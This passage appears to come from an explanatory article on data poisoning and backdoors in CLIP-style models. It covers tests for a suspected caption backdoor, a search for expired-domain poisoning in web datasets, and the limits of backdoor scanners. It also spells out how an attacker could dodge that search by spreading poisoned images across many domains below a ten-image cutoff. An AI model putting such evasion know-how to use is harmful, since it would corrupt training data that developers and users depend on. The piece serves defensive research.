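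Repeating the search on the same model for a hundred other ordinary captions of similar length would show whether the cake result is unusual. Neural Cleanse normally makes this kind of comparison between labels. If most of these captions also gave patterns of the same size with ASRs above 90%, the cake result would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

A more decisive test would be to remove the 798 pairs, retrain the model and repeat the search for the cake caption. If the ASR stayed near 92%, the pictures couldn't be the main cause. If it fell sharply in several models retrained this way, Huang and colleagues would probably be right. The test is feasible, since each model would take about 100 GPU hours.

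The figure of 798 cake pictures is for the smaller dataset, so it doesn't show how often such pictures appeared in the OpenCLIP model's training. The first step for that model would be to count them in Conceptual 12M.

The way Huang and colleagues measured the ASR also leaves some doubt. According to their project page, they added the cake caption as an extra class to the 1,000 ImageNet labels. A long, oddly worded caption might have an embedding far from those of the other labels, which could make it an easy target. Testing other unusual captions would show whether this matters. The result also doesn't show whether the pattern would affect a classifier that didn't include the cake caption.

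The cake pictures also differ from the poisoned images in a patch attack because they are alike all over, rather than sharing only a patch. Nothing in the training requires the model to recognise part of a cake on a photo of a ship. A simple test would be to paste a small copy of the real cake picture onto ordinary photos. If the model matched those photos to the exact caption much more often than to other captions about cakes, this would suggest it had learned something like a trigger.

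### The search for real attacks

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now returned different images. In Conceptual Captions, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one that met both conditions. It belonged to someone who buys up domain names, and it returned an advertisement for every image.

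The search was harder in LAION-400M because so many images had changed for harmless reasons. By April 2022, five months after the release the researchers examined, about 175 million images had noticeably changed, and 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one such image. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

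This is decent evidence that nobody had carried out a large, crude attack of this kind on those two datasets by 2022. A careful attacker could have escaped the search by spreading the images across more domains. In Conceptual Captions, 300 poisoned images would fit on 30 domains with ten images each, which is below the cutoff. The search also couldn't find poison that a site's original owner had added or that was there before the curators collected the links.

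In a 2024 security conference paper, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. There also appears to be no confirmed malicious backdoor in a public CLIP model. But few people have looked, and scanners such as DECREE and AMDET have been tested mostly on models that their developers backdoored themselves.

Finding no backdoors in a small sample of public models would be weak evidence that backdoors are rare. If someone scanned 50 randomly chosen public models with a perfect detector and found no backdoors, up to about 6% of all public models could still have one, at the 95% confidence level. If the detector caught only 10% of backdoored models, as DECREE did with BadCLIP++, that upper limit would rise to about 58%.

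Outsiders can't always search a model's training data for poison. LAION points out, for example, that OpenAI has not disclosed how it put together the training data for CLIP.

Harmful material can go unnoticed for a long time even in open data. LAION-5B came out in 2022, after its curators had filtered it for illegal content. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION then compared the dataset with child-protection organisations' lists of known material and found 2,236 suspect links, or 0.000038% of the total. It could do this quickly because it already had the image hashes from its work against poisoning, but nobody has a similar list of poisoned images.

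Confirming an attack would also require evidence of intent. Finding a few hundred patched photos with banana captions in the training data would be strong evidence, since they are unlikely to occur by chance. A defender with only the released model might recover a pattern that works on most images, as Huang and colleagues did, and still not know whether it came from an attacker, a repeated picture or ordinary training.
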